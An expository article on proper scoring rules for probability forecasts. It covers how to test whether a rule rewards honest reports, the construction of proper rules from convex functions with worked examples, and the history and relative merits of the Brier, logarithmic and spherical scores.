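# Proper scoring rules: why they reward honest probability reports

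## How to test whether a score rewards honesty

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Weather services use scoring rules to check their forecasts, economists use them to find out what people believe, and statisticians use them to fit and compare models. The forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus score their users with the two best-known rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

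The theory grew out of a problem in meteorology. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 70%, and an employer grades the reported probabilities at the end of the year. If reporting 100% would earn a better grade on average, the forecaster has a reason to report 100%, and the public gets a number the forecaster doesn't believe. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described weather forecasters "playing the system" in this way, since it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather.

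### The terms

The *belief*, p, is the probability the forecaster holds. The *report*, r, is the probability the forecaster states. For a yes/no event such as rain, one number is enough for each, because the probability of no rain is whatever remains. Write x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not, and S(r, x) for the score. The *expected score* of a report is the average of its two possible scores, weighted by the forecaster's own belief:

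E(r; p) = p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)

Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, warn against calling the p in this formula the "true" probability of the event, because it is one forecaster's belief at one time, and another forecaster may have a different one. The test below does not measure how good that belief is.

A scoring rule is *proper* if, whatever a forecaster believes, reporting that belief gives an expected score at least as high as any other report. It is *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower expected score, and *improper* if, for some belief, a different report gives a higher one. *Hedging* means reporting something other than one's belief to raise the expected score. The term includes exaggeration, such as writing 100% when less certain, as well as caution.

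Papers differ on what "proper" means and on whether higher scores are better. Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses "proper" for the strict property and "weakly proper" for the looser one, partly because the looser definition includes a rule that gives a score of zero whatever happens. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) treats a score as a reward, so higher is better, while most of the newer literature treats it as a penalty. Scores here are rewards unless the text calls them penalties, in which case one looks for the lowest expected score instead of the highest.

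### The test

1. Write out the expected score E(r; p) as a function of the report r, holding the belief p fixed.
2. Find the report or reports that maximize it, including the end points 0 and 1.
3. Check that r = p is among them for every p from 0 to 1. If so, the rule is proper. If r = p is the only maximum every time, the rule is strictly proper.

When the scores are smooth, you can do most of the second step with calculus. Jolliffe and Stephenson distinguish two cases. If the expected score only rises or only falls as the report r goes from 0 to 1, an extreme report scores best and the rule is improper. Otherwise, the best report lies in between, where the slope must be zero. So for a proper rule, the slope of E(r; p) with respect to r must be zero at r = p.

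A zero slope at r = p is not enough to show that a score rewards honesty. If someone mistakenly used a proper penalty as a reward, the slope would still be zero there, but the honest report would be the worst one available. One therefore also has to check the sign of the slope on either side of p.

### Four rules, one belief

The table gives the expected scores of a forecaster who believes p = 0.7, under four rules that the following paragraphs take in turn.

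| Report r | Linear (reward) | Quadratic (penalty) | Logarithmic (reward) | Zero-one (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.22 | −0.639 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

The *linear score*, the rule most people would think of first, is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster reports a probability r of rain, the score is r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting 0.7, but 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70 from reporting 1, so the rule is improper. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is p expects a score of (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r. This is a straight line in r, so the best report is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below one half.

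The linear score passes the test when p is 0, ½ or 1 (at ½, every report earns the same expected score) and fails for every other belief. The third step covers every p because testing only a few convenient cases can mislead. The average absolute error of a set of probabilities, where each error is |x − r|, is the same rule turned into a penalty, and it fails for the same reason. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) lists the linear score among improper rules that people still commonly use.

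The *quadratic penalty* squares the error instead: (x − r)². Its expected value is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². For p = 0.7, honesty costs 0.21, reporting 0.8 costs 0.22 and reporting 1 costs 0.30. The slope with respect to r is

−2p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r = 2(r − p)

which is negative when r is below p, zero at r = p and positive above it. The penalty falls until the report reaches the belief and rises afterwards, whatever p is, so the rule is strictly proper. One can also rearrange the expected penalty into p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first part is the cost of not knowing the outcome, which no report can remove, and the second is the extra cost of dishonesty. It grows with the square of the misstatement, which is why shading the report from 0.7 to 0.8 costs only 0.01.

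The quadratic rule is a corrected version of the linear rule. *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) corrects the linear score for continuous quantities such as temperature by doubling the reward and subtracting a penalty that grows as the forecast becomes more concentrated. For a yes/no event, the penalty is r² + (1 − r)², where r is the reported probability. The corrected reward is then the quadratic rule, 1 − 2(x − r)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports it expects 0.58 under both rules. Reporting 1 instead raises the expected reward to 0.70 under the linear rule but lowers it to 0.40 under the quadratic rule.

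The *logarithmic score* pays the natural logarithm of the probability put on what happened, ln r or ln(1 − r). These are negative numbers, with zero as the best possible. Honesty at p = 0.7 earns −0.611 and reporting 0.8 earns −0.639. The slope of the expected score is

p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) = (p − r) / (r(1 − r))

The denominator is positive for any r strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope has the same sign as p − r, and the expected score rises until r = p and then falls. A forecaster who is certain (p = 0 or 1) also does best by reporting p, so the rule is strictly proper. Unlike the quadratic penalty, which is always finite, this rule gives a score of minus infinity to a forecaster who reports 1 before a dry day or 0 before a rainy one.

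Last, the *zero-one score* gives 1 point if the side the forecaster called more likely turns out right and 0 otherwise, except that a report of exactly one half gets half a point. A forecaster with p = 0.7 expects 0.70 from any report above one half, 0.50 from one half and 0.30 from anything below. No report does better than the honest one, but 0.51 and 0.99 do just as well, so the rule is proper without being strictly proper. It gives the forecaster no reason to state the probability itself correctly, though it may be enough for a designer who only needs to know which side the forecaster favors.

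Testing candidate scoring rules one at a time can be slow. A shortcut is to use the fact that every proper rule comes from a convex function.

### What one may change without harm

A designer often wants to adjust a rule, to make the payments positive, say, or large enough to matter. Two adjustments are always safe. Take any rule S, multiply it by a positive constant a, and add an amount c(x) that depends on the outcome but not on the report. The new expected score is

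a · E(r; p) + p · c(1) + (1 − p) · c(0)

The last two terms do not contain r, so they only move the curve up or down. Multiplying by a stretches the curve vertically. Neither change affects the r at which the curve peaks, so a proper rule stays proper and a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper. A $100 bonus for every rainy day adds $70 to our forecaster's expected pay whatever the report. Increasing the scale of the quadratic penalty from $1 to $1,000 raises the expected cost of reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 from one cent to $10.

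These two changes account for much of the variety among published scoring rules. Roulston, in *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"*, writes the logarithmic rule as a penalty with base-2 logarithms. The expected penalty for an honest report at p = 0.7 is then 0.881, instead of 0.611 with natural logarithms, but the incentives are the same.

But the multiplier must not depend on the outcome. Suppose an employer who cares more about wet days doubles the quadratic penalty whenever it rains. The expected penalty becomes 2p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which is lowest at r = 2p/(1 + p). The forecaster who believes 0.7 should now report 0.82. *Skill scores*, which express a forecaster's score as an improvement on some reference forecast, can have a similar problem. If the reference comes from older records, the denominator is constant and the score still rewards honesty. If it comes from the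 same outcomes that the forecaster is predicting, the denominator depends on them, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that the skill score is then generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The gain from hedging shrinks toward zero, though, as the number of forecasts grows.

MacKay (2025) observes in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a nonlinear function of a proper score is generally improper. An employer who wants to pay a weather forecaster by Brier score should therefore make the bonus proportional to the score rather than set a threshold for it. More broadly, the test applies only to forecasters who maximize their expected score.

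### Brier, Good and the word "proper"

Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for every category, here rain and no rain, and averages these sums over all the forecasts. With two categories, the result is twice the penalty used above, so it ranges from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for forecasts that are certain and wrong every time.

Brier illustrated it with ten forecasts of rain, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart, and so had to give the same probability each time, would do best with 0.3, the relative frequency of rain, and would score 0.42. Saying 0.2 every time, perhaps because older records suggested it, would score 0.44. Brier stated the general result that, among constant forecasts, the relative frequencies give the lowest penalty. The calculation is the quadratic one above, with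 the observed frequency in place of the belief.

Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with the first attempt at a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. That seems fair as a description of his aim, but his result about constant forecasts is narrower than properness. For forecasters who can tell one day from the next, Brier relied on experience to soon show them that forecasting only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it worsened their scores. Waghmare and Ziegel attribute the first clear statement of the general property to John McCarthy in 1956.

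The statistician I. J. Good reached the logarithmic score from the theory of rational behavior. His paper *Rational Decisions* (1952) suggested a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted a connection with information theory. *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables* (2013) gives the payment as log(br) if the event occurs and log(b(1 − r)) if it does not.

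The constant b prevents a forecaster from earning a positive average score in the long run by quoting the average frequency every time. Where it rains on 30% of days, this requires log b = 0.611, or b of about 1.84, so that someone who says 0.3 every day averages zero. (*Model Criticism* gives 0.611 as b itself, which would not have the intended effect.) Since log b is the same for every report, it sets the zero point without changing the incentives. Bröcker and Smith recount that Good suggested varying the UK Met Office's funding with its score.

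Neither paper gave the property its present name. Gneiting and Raftery think Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy coined "proper" in a 1968 article on good probability assessors, and they trace the general idea back at least as far as Good.

### Scoring models that have no motives

The case for properness has so far rested on incentives. Bröcker and Smith argue that properness also matters when the forecasts come from a computer program, for a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's behavior.

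In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 days, one weather model gave rain a probability of 0.7 every day and another gave it a probability of 1. It rained on 700 of the days, so 0.7 was about the best single probability to give, while the second model was certain and wrong 300 times. Yet the linear score averages 0.58 for the first model and 0.70 for the second, so choosing by that score would mean picking the worse model, even though neither model's forecasts were adjusted to suit the score. The quadratic penalty correctly favors the first model, with averages of 0.21 for the first and 0.30 for the second. The logarithmic score also favors the first, because the second model scores minus infinity.

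Bröcker and Smith treat this as a question of internal consistency. An improper score gives, for at least one forecast, a better expected score to a different forecast even when the outcomes follow the first. This defect lies in the score alone, so one can find it before collecting any data and without assuming that a "true" probability exists. It also affects fitting. Tuning a model for the best linear score on those 1,000 days would push its probability of rain from 0.7 up to 1.

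The argument does not establish a single correct ranking of forecasters. Waghmare and Ziegel note that when both forecasters are imperfect, two proper rules can rank them in opposite orders, and that this disagreement may persist however much more data is collected.

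## How to build a proper rule from a convex function

A designer can build a proper rule from a convex function instead of guessing a rule and testing it. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Every proper rule comes from such a function and, apart from a complication at probabilities of 0 and 1, every such function gives a proper rule. The function is the *honest expected score*, G(p), the score a forecaster who believes p expects from reporting p.

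By the theorem for finitely many outcomes, a scoring rule is proper exactly when G is convex and the scores at each report r form a *subgradient* of G at r. A subgradient is the slope of a line (a plane, if there are more than two outcomes) that touches G at r and never rises above it. Where G is smooth, the line is the tangent and the subgradient is the derivative. The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches.

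### Why the theorem holds

If a forecaster reports 0.8 for a yes/no event, the score has only two possible values. The expected score is therefore a straight line in the forecaster's belief p, running from S(0.8, 0) at p = 0 to S(0.8, 1) at p = 1. Every other report has its own line, and a forecaster who believes p wants the report whose line is highest at p.

Suppose the rule is proper. Then at each p, no line is higher than the one for the report r = p, whose height there is G(p). So G is the upper edge of the family of lines, and an upper edge of straight lines is convex. Halfway between two beliefs, for example, the height of any line is the average of its heights at the two beliefs. Neither of those heights can exceed G, so G at the midpoint is at most the average of its values at the two beliefs. The line for report r meets G at p = r and never rises above it, so its slope, S(r, 1)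 − S(r, 0), is a subgradient of G at r.

The construction starts with a convex function G and, for each report r, a line that touches G at r and never rises above it. S(r, 1) is the line's height at p = 1, and S(r, 0) is its height at p = 0. If a forecaster believes p and reports r, their expected score is the line's height at p, which is at most G(p). Reporting p gives an expected score of exactly G(p), so no other report has a higher one.

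If G is strictly convex, each line touches it at only one point, and every dishonest report has a lower expected score than the honest one. If G has a straight stretch, a line that touches the middle of the stretch touches all of it, so a forecaster whose true probability lies there can report any other probability in the stretch and expect the same score. The same argument works for more than two outcomes, with planes instead of lines. Border, in *Convexity and incentive design*, calls the proof "surprisingly easy".

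### The recipe for yes/no events

The line that touches G at r has height G(r) + G′(r)(p − r) at belief p, where G′(r) is the subgradient. Setting p to 1 and then to 0 gives the two scores:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

For example, the convex function G(p) = p² − p has derivative 2p − 1. A report of r then scores r² − r + (1 − r)(2r − 1) = −(1 − r)² if the event happens and r² − r − r(2r − 1) = −r² if it doesn't. This is the quadratic penalty with its sign reversed.

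The recipe also works for convex functions that don't correspond to a named rule. Take G(p) = p⁴, with derivative 4p³. The scores are 4r³ − 3r⁴ if it rains and −3r⁴ if it doesn't. The theorem guarantees that this pair rewards honesty, though that would be hard to guess from the formulas. The last column below is for a forecaster who believes p = 0.7.

| Report r | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score |
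|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4752 | −0.3888 | 0.2160 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.6517 | −0.7203 | 0.2401 |
| 0.8 | 0.8192 | −1.2288 | 0.2048 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −0.2 |

Honesty earns 0.7⁴ = 0.2401. Reporting 0.8 earns 0.2048, a loss of 0.0353, while an equal understatement loses only 0.0241.

### What a misreport costs

The loss from reporting r while believing p is the gap at p between G and the line drawn at r:

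D(p, r) = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r)

This is the *Bregman divergence* of G, which is also used in optimization and machine learning. In the example it is 0.2401 − 0.4096 + 2.048 × 0.1 = 0.0353, consistent with the table. For the quadratic rule it is (p − r)², the loss from dishonesty in the previous section. For the logarithmic rule it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of information theory. Swapping the belief and the report can change the loss. Under the p⁴ rule, someone who believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 loses 0.0323 instead of 0.0353.

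Papers that treat scores as penalties reverse the sign, so the honest expected penalty is concave. Waghmare and Ziegel follow common practice in calling this expected penalty the *entropy* of the rule. For the logarithmic penalty, it is Shannon's entropy. The divergence is the same in both conventions.

Small misreports lose little expected score under most of the familiar rules. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that if the scores change by at most a constant times the change in the report, the loss is at most a constant times the square of the misstatement. Under the p⁴ rule, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.71 loses about 0.0003, less than a hundredth of the loss from reporting 0.8. If the scores are bounded but not limited in how fast they change, the loss can grow in direct proportion to the misstatement. Under the zero-one score, for example, a forecaster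 who believes 0.49 and reports 0.51 loses 0.02.

### Why a convex G is not enough

A rule can have a convex honest expected score and still be improper, as the average absolute error shows. A forecaster who believes p and reports it expects an absolute error of p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p). Brier's original two-category penalty, 2(x − r)², has the same honest expected value. Written as rewards, both rules have G(p) = 2p² − 2p, which is strictly convex, but Brier's rule is strictly proper and the absolute error is improper. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, credit Matthew Parry with the observation.

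The two sets of lines differ in slope. The Brier lines have slope 4r − 2, the derivative of G at r, while the absolute-error lines have slope 2r − 1, which is half as steep. Each absolute-error line meets G at r but, except when r = ½, crosses it there instead of being tangent to it. The line for r = 0.7 lies above G just to the left of 0.7, so a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a score of −0.46 from reporting 0.7 and −0.48 from honestly reporting 0.6.

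One can repair an improper rule by going back to the upper edge of its lines, which is convex whether or not the rule is proper. The employer takes the report r, finds the best report for someone who believes r, and scores that instead. Honesty is then optimal because the employer already makes any adjustment that would benefit the forecaster. Brehmer and Gneiting call this *properization*. It can discard much of the information in a report. Under absolute error, for example, the best report is always 0 or 1, so the repaired rule is the zero-one score.

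The repair also fails when no best report exists. Suppose a temperature forecaster states a mean and a variance, and the penalty is the squared error divided by the stated variance. If the variance has no upper limit, stating a larger variance always lowers the expected penalty.

### More than two outcomes

For m outcomes, the belief and the report are lists of m probabilities, and the slope of G has one component for each outcome. Gneiting and Raftery give the score when outcome i happens as

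S(r, i) = G(r) + G′ᵢ(r) − Σⱼ rⱼG′ⱼ(r)

With G(p) = Σⱼ pⱼ² − 1, this gives 2rᵢ − Σⱼ rⱼ² − 1, which is Brier's penalty with the sign reversed.

Using only the middle term, the derivative, gives 2rᵢ, which is twice the linear score and so is improper. The derivative determines only the plane's tilt, and the other two terms set its height. Because probabilities add up to 1, adding the same amount to every component of the slope changes the plane's height but not its tilt over the possible beliefs.

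Many of the older papers use a second method. They extend G from probabilities to all lists of non-negative numbers, so that doubling every number doubles G. The scores are then the derivatives of the extended function. Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, recounts a small dispute over this. Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1959 that the logarithmic score, ln pᵢ, is not the derivative of its honest expected score, Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, because that derivative is ln pᵢ + 1. Arlo Hendrickson and Robert Buehler answered in 1971 that it is the derivative of the extended version. The extra 1 is a constant, so the logarithmic rule is proper with or without it. With the quadratic rule, the derivative of the original function lacks a term that depends on the report, and the rule is not proper without that term.

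### A proper rule as a bundle of bets

In 1989, Mark Schervish gave a more concrete interpretation of yes/no rules. Suppose tickets that pay 1 if it rains are on sale at every price between 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes the probability of rain is p expects a profit of p − q from a ticket priced at q, so the ticket is worth buying if q is below p. The forecaster only states a number r, and the employer buys every ticket priced below r on their behalf.

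A forecaster who reports honestly buys exactly the tickets that make money on average. Reporting too high a probability adds tickets that lose money on average, and reporting too low a probability leaves out tickets that would have made money. This holds however many tickets there are at each price, so any stock of tickets gives a proper rule. The rule is strictly proper if every range of prices contains some tickets.

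The recipe shows how many tickets a given rule contains. If the report rises from r by a small amount dr, the score for rain rises by (1 − r)G″(r)dr and the score for a dry day falls by rG″(r)dr. That is the payoff from G″(r)dr tickets bought at price r. The weight on each price is therefore the second derivative of G, which cannot be negative because G is convex. (Gneiting and Raftery print the weight as −G″, which fits the concave entropy of the penalty convention.)

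The p⁴ rule has a weight of 12q² at price q, so most of its tickets are expensive ones. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 0.8 buys all the tickets priced between 0.7 and 0.8, each at an expected loss of q − 0.7. Adding up these losses gives

∫ (q − 0.7) · 12q² dq, from 0.7 to 0.8, = 0.0353

which is the Bregman divergence again.

At a kink, the slope of G jumps. For the zero-one score, G is the larger of p and 1 − p, so its slope changes only at one half. Reports of 0.51 and 0.99 lie on the same straight segment of G and therefore earn the same score, whichever outcome occurs. At the kink itself, several lines touch G from below, and a designer may pick any of them. Picking the horizontal one gives a report of exactly one half half a point under either outcome.

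Gneiting and Raftery's version of Schervish's theorem also gives the converse, that under mild continuity conditions every proper yes/no rule is a bundle of this kind plus amounts that depend only on the outcome. Those amounts add a straight line to G, so they don't change G″.

### Selling the weatherman the business

Foster and Hart note that the same construction turns every decision problem into a proper rule. An action has a payoff for each outcome, so its expected payoff is a linear function of the belief. The expected payoff of the best action is the maximum of these functions and is therefore convex. The forecaster's score is the actual payoff of the action that is best according to the report.

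John McCarthy, the computer scientist who designed the programming language Lisp, published a version of this idea in his 1956 paper *Measures of the Value of Information*. McCarthy (1981) summarized it in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman for advice and wants him to report honest probabilities and to run the same experiments the client would run if paying for them. The client can achieve both by, in effect, selling the weatherman the business and making a side bet with him on the weather, at odds that are fair given what everyone believed before any experiments.

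Suppose a concert earns $2,000 on a dry day and $1,000 on a wet one, and a $300 tent would prevent the loss from rain. The tent is worth putting up if the probability of rain is above 0.3. Everyone initially puts that probability at 0.2, so the concert's expected value is $1,800 without a tent. The weatherman buys the concert at that price. He also takes a side bet that pays him $800 if it rains and costs him $200 if it stays dry. The bet is fair at a probability of 0.2 and exactly cancels his risk, so if he learns nothing more, he breaks even whatever the weather.

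If his experiments move his belief to 0.7, he puts up the tent. He then gains $700 if it rains and loses $300 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of $400. The information is worth the same amount to the business, because the expected rain damage without the tent would have been $700, and the tent costs $300. So he will run an experiment when its expected value to the business exceeds its cost. The side bet doesn't distort that choice, because before an experiment, the beliefs it might lead to must average 0.2, where the bet is worth nothing.

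A designer can adjust any proper rule by subtracting the score that a chosen baseline forecast would have earned. *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (Forbes, 2012) uses this to move the minimum of G to the baseline. Anyone who reports the baseline then scores zero, and under a strictly proper rule an honest forecaster who believes anything else expects a positive score.

McCarthy saw that the arrangement fails if the weatherman cannot afford the business. He also told Shubik that a reader named Gleason had found an error in the 1956 paper, affecting the case of two possible weathers, but that he had lost interest and "never understood exactly what was at issue". In the letter, he didn't say what the error was. The error does not affect the two-outcome theorem as stated here, because the argument with lines proves it directly.

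### Who proved it, and what infinite scores add

McCarthy's paper is two pages long and leaves out the proofs. Waggoner quotes its claim that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve", along with a remark that one must take the derivative "in a suitable generalized sense". Border and Forbes credit the proof to Hendrickson and Buehler's 1971 paper, which also extended the result beyond finitely many outcomes.

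Leonard Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* appeared in the same year. Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, related scoring rules to other economic devices for revealing what people believe, and to the question of what a personal probability is. If a probability is a disposition to choose among bets, a proper rule is a menu of bets, and the bet a person chooses reveals their probability. Savage died a month before publication. The paper drew on at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, according to Sono's Japanese study of its final section, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006).

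Savage's theorem covers only rules with finite scores, and Waggoner notes that Savage deliberately excluded the logarithmic score. Under that rule, the expected score for an honest report is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). The graph of this function becomes vertical at p = 0 and p = 1, so no line with a finite slope is tangent to it there. A designer who requires finite scores therefore cannot use every convex function.

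Gneiting and Raftery require only that a rule be *regular*, which allows the logarithmic score. With finitely many outcomes, this means that every score is finite, except that an outcome the forecaster called impossible may score minus infinity. An honest forecaster's expected score is still finite, because they give that outcome zero probability. A score of plus infinity is not allowed, because a report that could earn it would be optimal for everyone who gave the outcome in question any chance.

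Their theorem also covers outcomes of any kind, such as a temperature or a rainfall map, with integrals in place of sums. Waghmare and Ziegel regard it as the first complete characterization, because Hendrickson and Buehler's covered only distributions with a density on the real line.

Waggoner later settled some points that specialists had mostly assumed. If forecasters may report any probabilities over a finite set of outcomes and scores of minus infinity are allowed, every convex function gives a proper rule, whichever touching planes the designer picks, and every strictly convex function gives a strictly proper one. If the designer restricts the permitted reports, some convex functions no longer give a proper rule, and others do so only with certain planes.

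## How to choose a rule for categories, ordered outcomes and quantities

Strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters in opposite orders because they all give the true probability the best expected score but penalize other reports differently. Suppose it rains on 10% of days, and one forecaster says 2% every day while another says 20%. Under the quadratic penalty, their long-run average losses exceed those of someone who always says 10% by 0.0064 and 0.0100 respectively, so the forecaster who says 2% does better. Under the logarithmic score, the excess losses are 0.084 and 0.037, so the forecaster who says 20% does better.

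*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) concludes that nobody can say definitively which of two imperfect forecasting systems is better without some additional measure of quality. Real forecasters are imperfect, so a designer choosing a rule has to decide which errors matter most. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) describes the literature on choosing a rule as very sparse, compared with the large literature on which rules are proper.

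### Unordered categories

When the possible outcomes have no natural order, as with the winner of an election, people usually choose one of these three rules. Again, r is a list of probabilities, and i is the outcome that happens.

| Rule (as a reward) | Score | Honest expected score G(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln rᵢ | Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ |
| Brier | 2rᵢ − Σ rⱼ² − 1 | Σ pⱼ² − 1 |
| Spherical | rᵢ / √(Σ rⱼ²) | √(Σ pⱼ²) |

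The *spherical score* is the probability that the report r gives to the actual outcome, divided by the length of r as a vector. If p is the vector of believed probabilities, the expected score is the length of p times the cosine of the angle between p and r. This is highest when p and r point the same way, which happens only when r = p because the probabilities in each add up to 1.

Suppose the first of three candidates wins. Forecast A was (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) and forecast B was (0.52, 0.48, 0).

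| Rule | A | B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (reward) | −0.693 | −0.654 | B |
| Brier (penalty) | 0.375 | 0.461 | A |
| Spherical (reward) | 0.816 | 0.735 | A |

The logarithmic score favors B because it depends only on the probability given to the winner, and B gave the winner slightly more. The other two rules also depend on how the forecast divided the remaining probability, and they penalize B for putting nearly all of it on one losing candidate. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) cites a real comparison, a 2007 study by Bickel, in which the three rules ranked competing forecasts differently.

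### The case for the logarithmic score

A rule is *local* if the score depends only on the probability given to what happened. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper rule with this property, apart from changes of scale and added constants. To see why, suppose the score is f(rᵢ) for some smooth function f. Moving a little probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2 must leave the expected score level at the honest report, so

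p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂)

With a third outcome, p₁ and p₂ can vary separately because the third takes whatever probability is left. The product x·f′(x) must therefore be the same constant for every x, which makes f a multiple of ln x plus a constant. With only two outcomes, p₂ must equal 1 − p₁, so the product only needs to have the same value at x and 1 − x. The quadratic rule, f(x) = −(1 − x)², satisfies this much weaker condition.

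Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966, and Bernardo proved a version for probability densities in 1979. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* shows that the result holds even if f isn't smooth, as long as a higher probability for the actual outcome always earns a better score.

McCutcheon also argues that a good rule ought to be local. Suppose someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if it lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but Amy thinks the die has a one-third chance of showing a six and Beatrice thinks it has a one-half chance. Their reports for heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six are (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). If the coin lands heads, Amy's Brier penalty is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. This is an odd way to grade a single forecast,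 though over many repetitions whichever of them was right about the die would still have the lower average penalty.

The logarithmic score has a more practical advantage when there are very many outcomes. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible sets of results. The probability of the actual set is the product of the probabilities given to each match result in turn, so its logarithmic score is the sum of the scores for the 63 matches. Calculating the Brier penalty requires the probability of every possible set. Adding up Brier penalties match by match is easy, but it is a different rule and can rank forecasts differently.

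McCutcheon shows this with two cities. One forecaster gives rain a probability of ½ in both New York and Tokyo. Another gives it ⅓ in New York and ⅘ in Tokyo. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both cities. Adding the two yes/no penalties gives the first forecaster 0.500 and the second 0.484, so the second is ahead. Scoring the four possible combinations as a single question gives them 0.750 and 0.844, so the first is ahead. Under the logarithmic score, the second is ahead either way.

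The main objection to the logarithmic score is that it can be minus infinity, as it would have been for forecast B if the third candidate had won. Shuford and his colleagues, despite their theorem, asked how one could give a student such a score. McCutcheon replies that a forecaster can easily avoid it, since even an event given a one-in-a-trillion chance scores about −40 in base-2 logarithms if it happens.

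The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that the rule is also too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which forecasters rarely have good grounds to tell apart. McCutcheon answers that such differences usually matter little on average. If a coin has a 10⁻⁵ chance of landing on its edge and a forecaster says 10⁻⁵⁰, the expected loss is only about 0.001. But if the coin lands on its edge, the forecaster scores −115, as much as they would lose on 166 fair tosses. In a contest with a few dozen questions, one such surprise could decide the winner, even though the average loss is small.

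### The case for the quadratic and spherical scores

Savage showed in 1971 that, for a yes/no event, only the quadratic rule makes the loss from reporting r while believing p the same as the loss from reporting p while believing r. For a smooth G, setting the two losses equal gives

G(p) − G(r) = (p − r) · (G′(p) + G′(r)) / 2

The average slope of G between any two points therefore equals the average of its slopes at those two points. This holds for every pair of points only if the slope is linear, so G must be quadratic.

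Selten made this symmetry, which he called neutrality, one of four axioms that together single out the Brier score for any number of categories. He argued that if one of two theories is right and we don't know which, the measured distance between the wrong theory and the truth shouldn't depend on which theory is wrong. The logarithmic score satisfies only the other three axioms.

McCutcheon rejects neutrality with an example. One forecaster says ½ for an event whose probability is ¼, another says ¼ for an independent event whose probability is ½, and each is right about the other's event. Their Brier losses are equal when each is scored only on the event they got wrong, but when both are scored on the four combinations of the two events, the first loses 0.063 and the second 0.078. Under the logarithmic score, each forecaster loses the same amount either way. The symmetry Selten wanted therefore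 depends on how one groups the questions. This symmetry also seems unattractive where rare disasters matter, because saying 0 when the truth is 1% can be a much worse mistake than saying 1% when the truth is 0.

The Brier score's more practical advantage is that it is bounded, so a designer knows the worst score any forecast can receive. The spherical score is also bounded, between 0 and 1. Doubling every number in a report doesn't change its spherical score, so the numbers needn't add up to 1. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this helps with statistical models that give relative probabilities but whose total would take too much computation to find.

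### Fitting the rule to a decision

For yes/no events, the rules differ only in the weights from the ticket construction. Each price q represents a decision threshold, such as the probability of rain above which someone takes precautions. A misreport does harm when it falls on the opposite side of q from the forecaster's true belief, and the weight at q sets how much that harm counts. The weights below are for the quadratic penalty (x − r)², the natural-log score and the spherical score.

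| Threshold q | Quadratic: 2 | Logarithmic: 1/(q(1 − q)) | Spherical: (q² + (1 − q)²)^(−3/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 101 | 1.0 |

Only the proportions within a column matter. The quadratic rule weights all thresholds equally, the spherical rule gives most weight to the middle, and the logarithmic rule gives most to the extremes. These weights explain the disagreement over the two rain forecasters. Saying 2% when the true probability is 10% misleads people with thresholds between 2% and 10%, where the logarithmic weight falls from 51 to 11. Saying 20% misleads those with thresholds between 10% and 20%, where it falls from 11 to 6.

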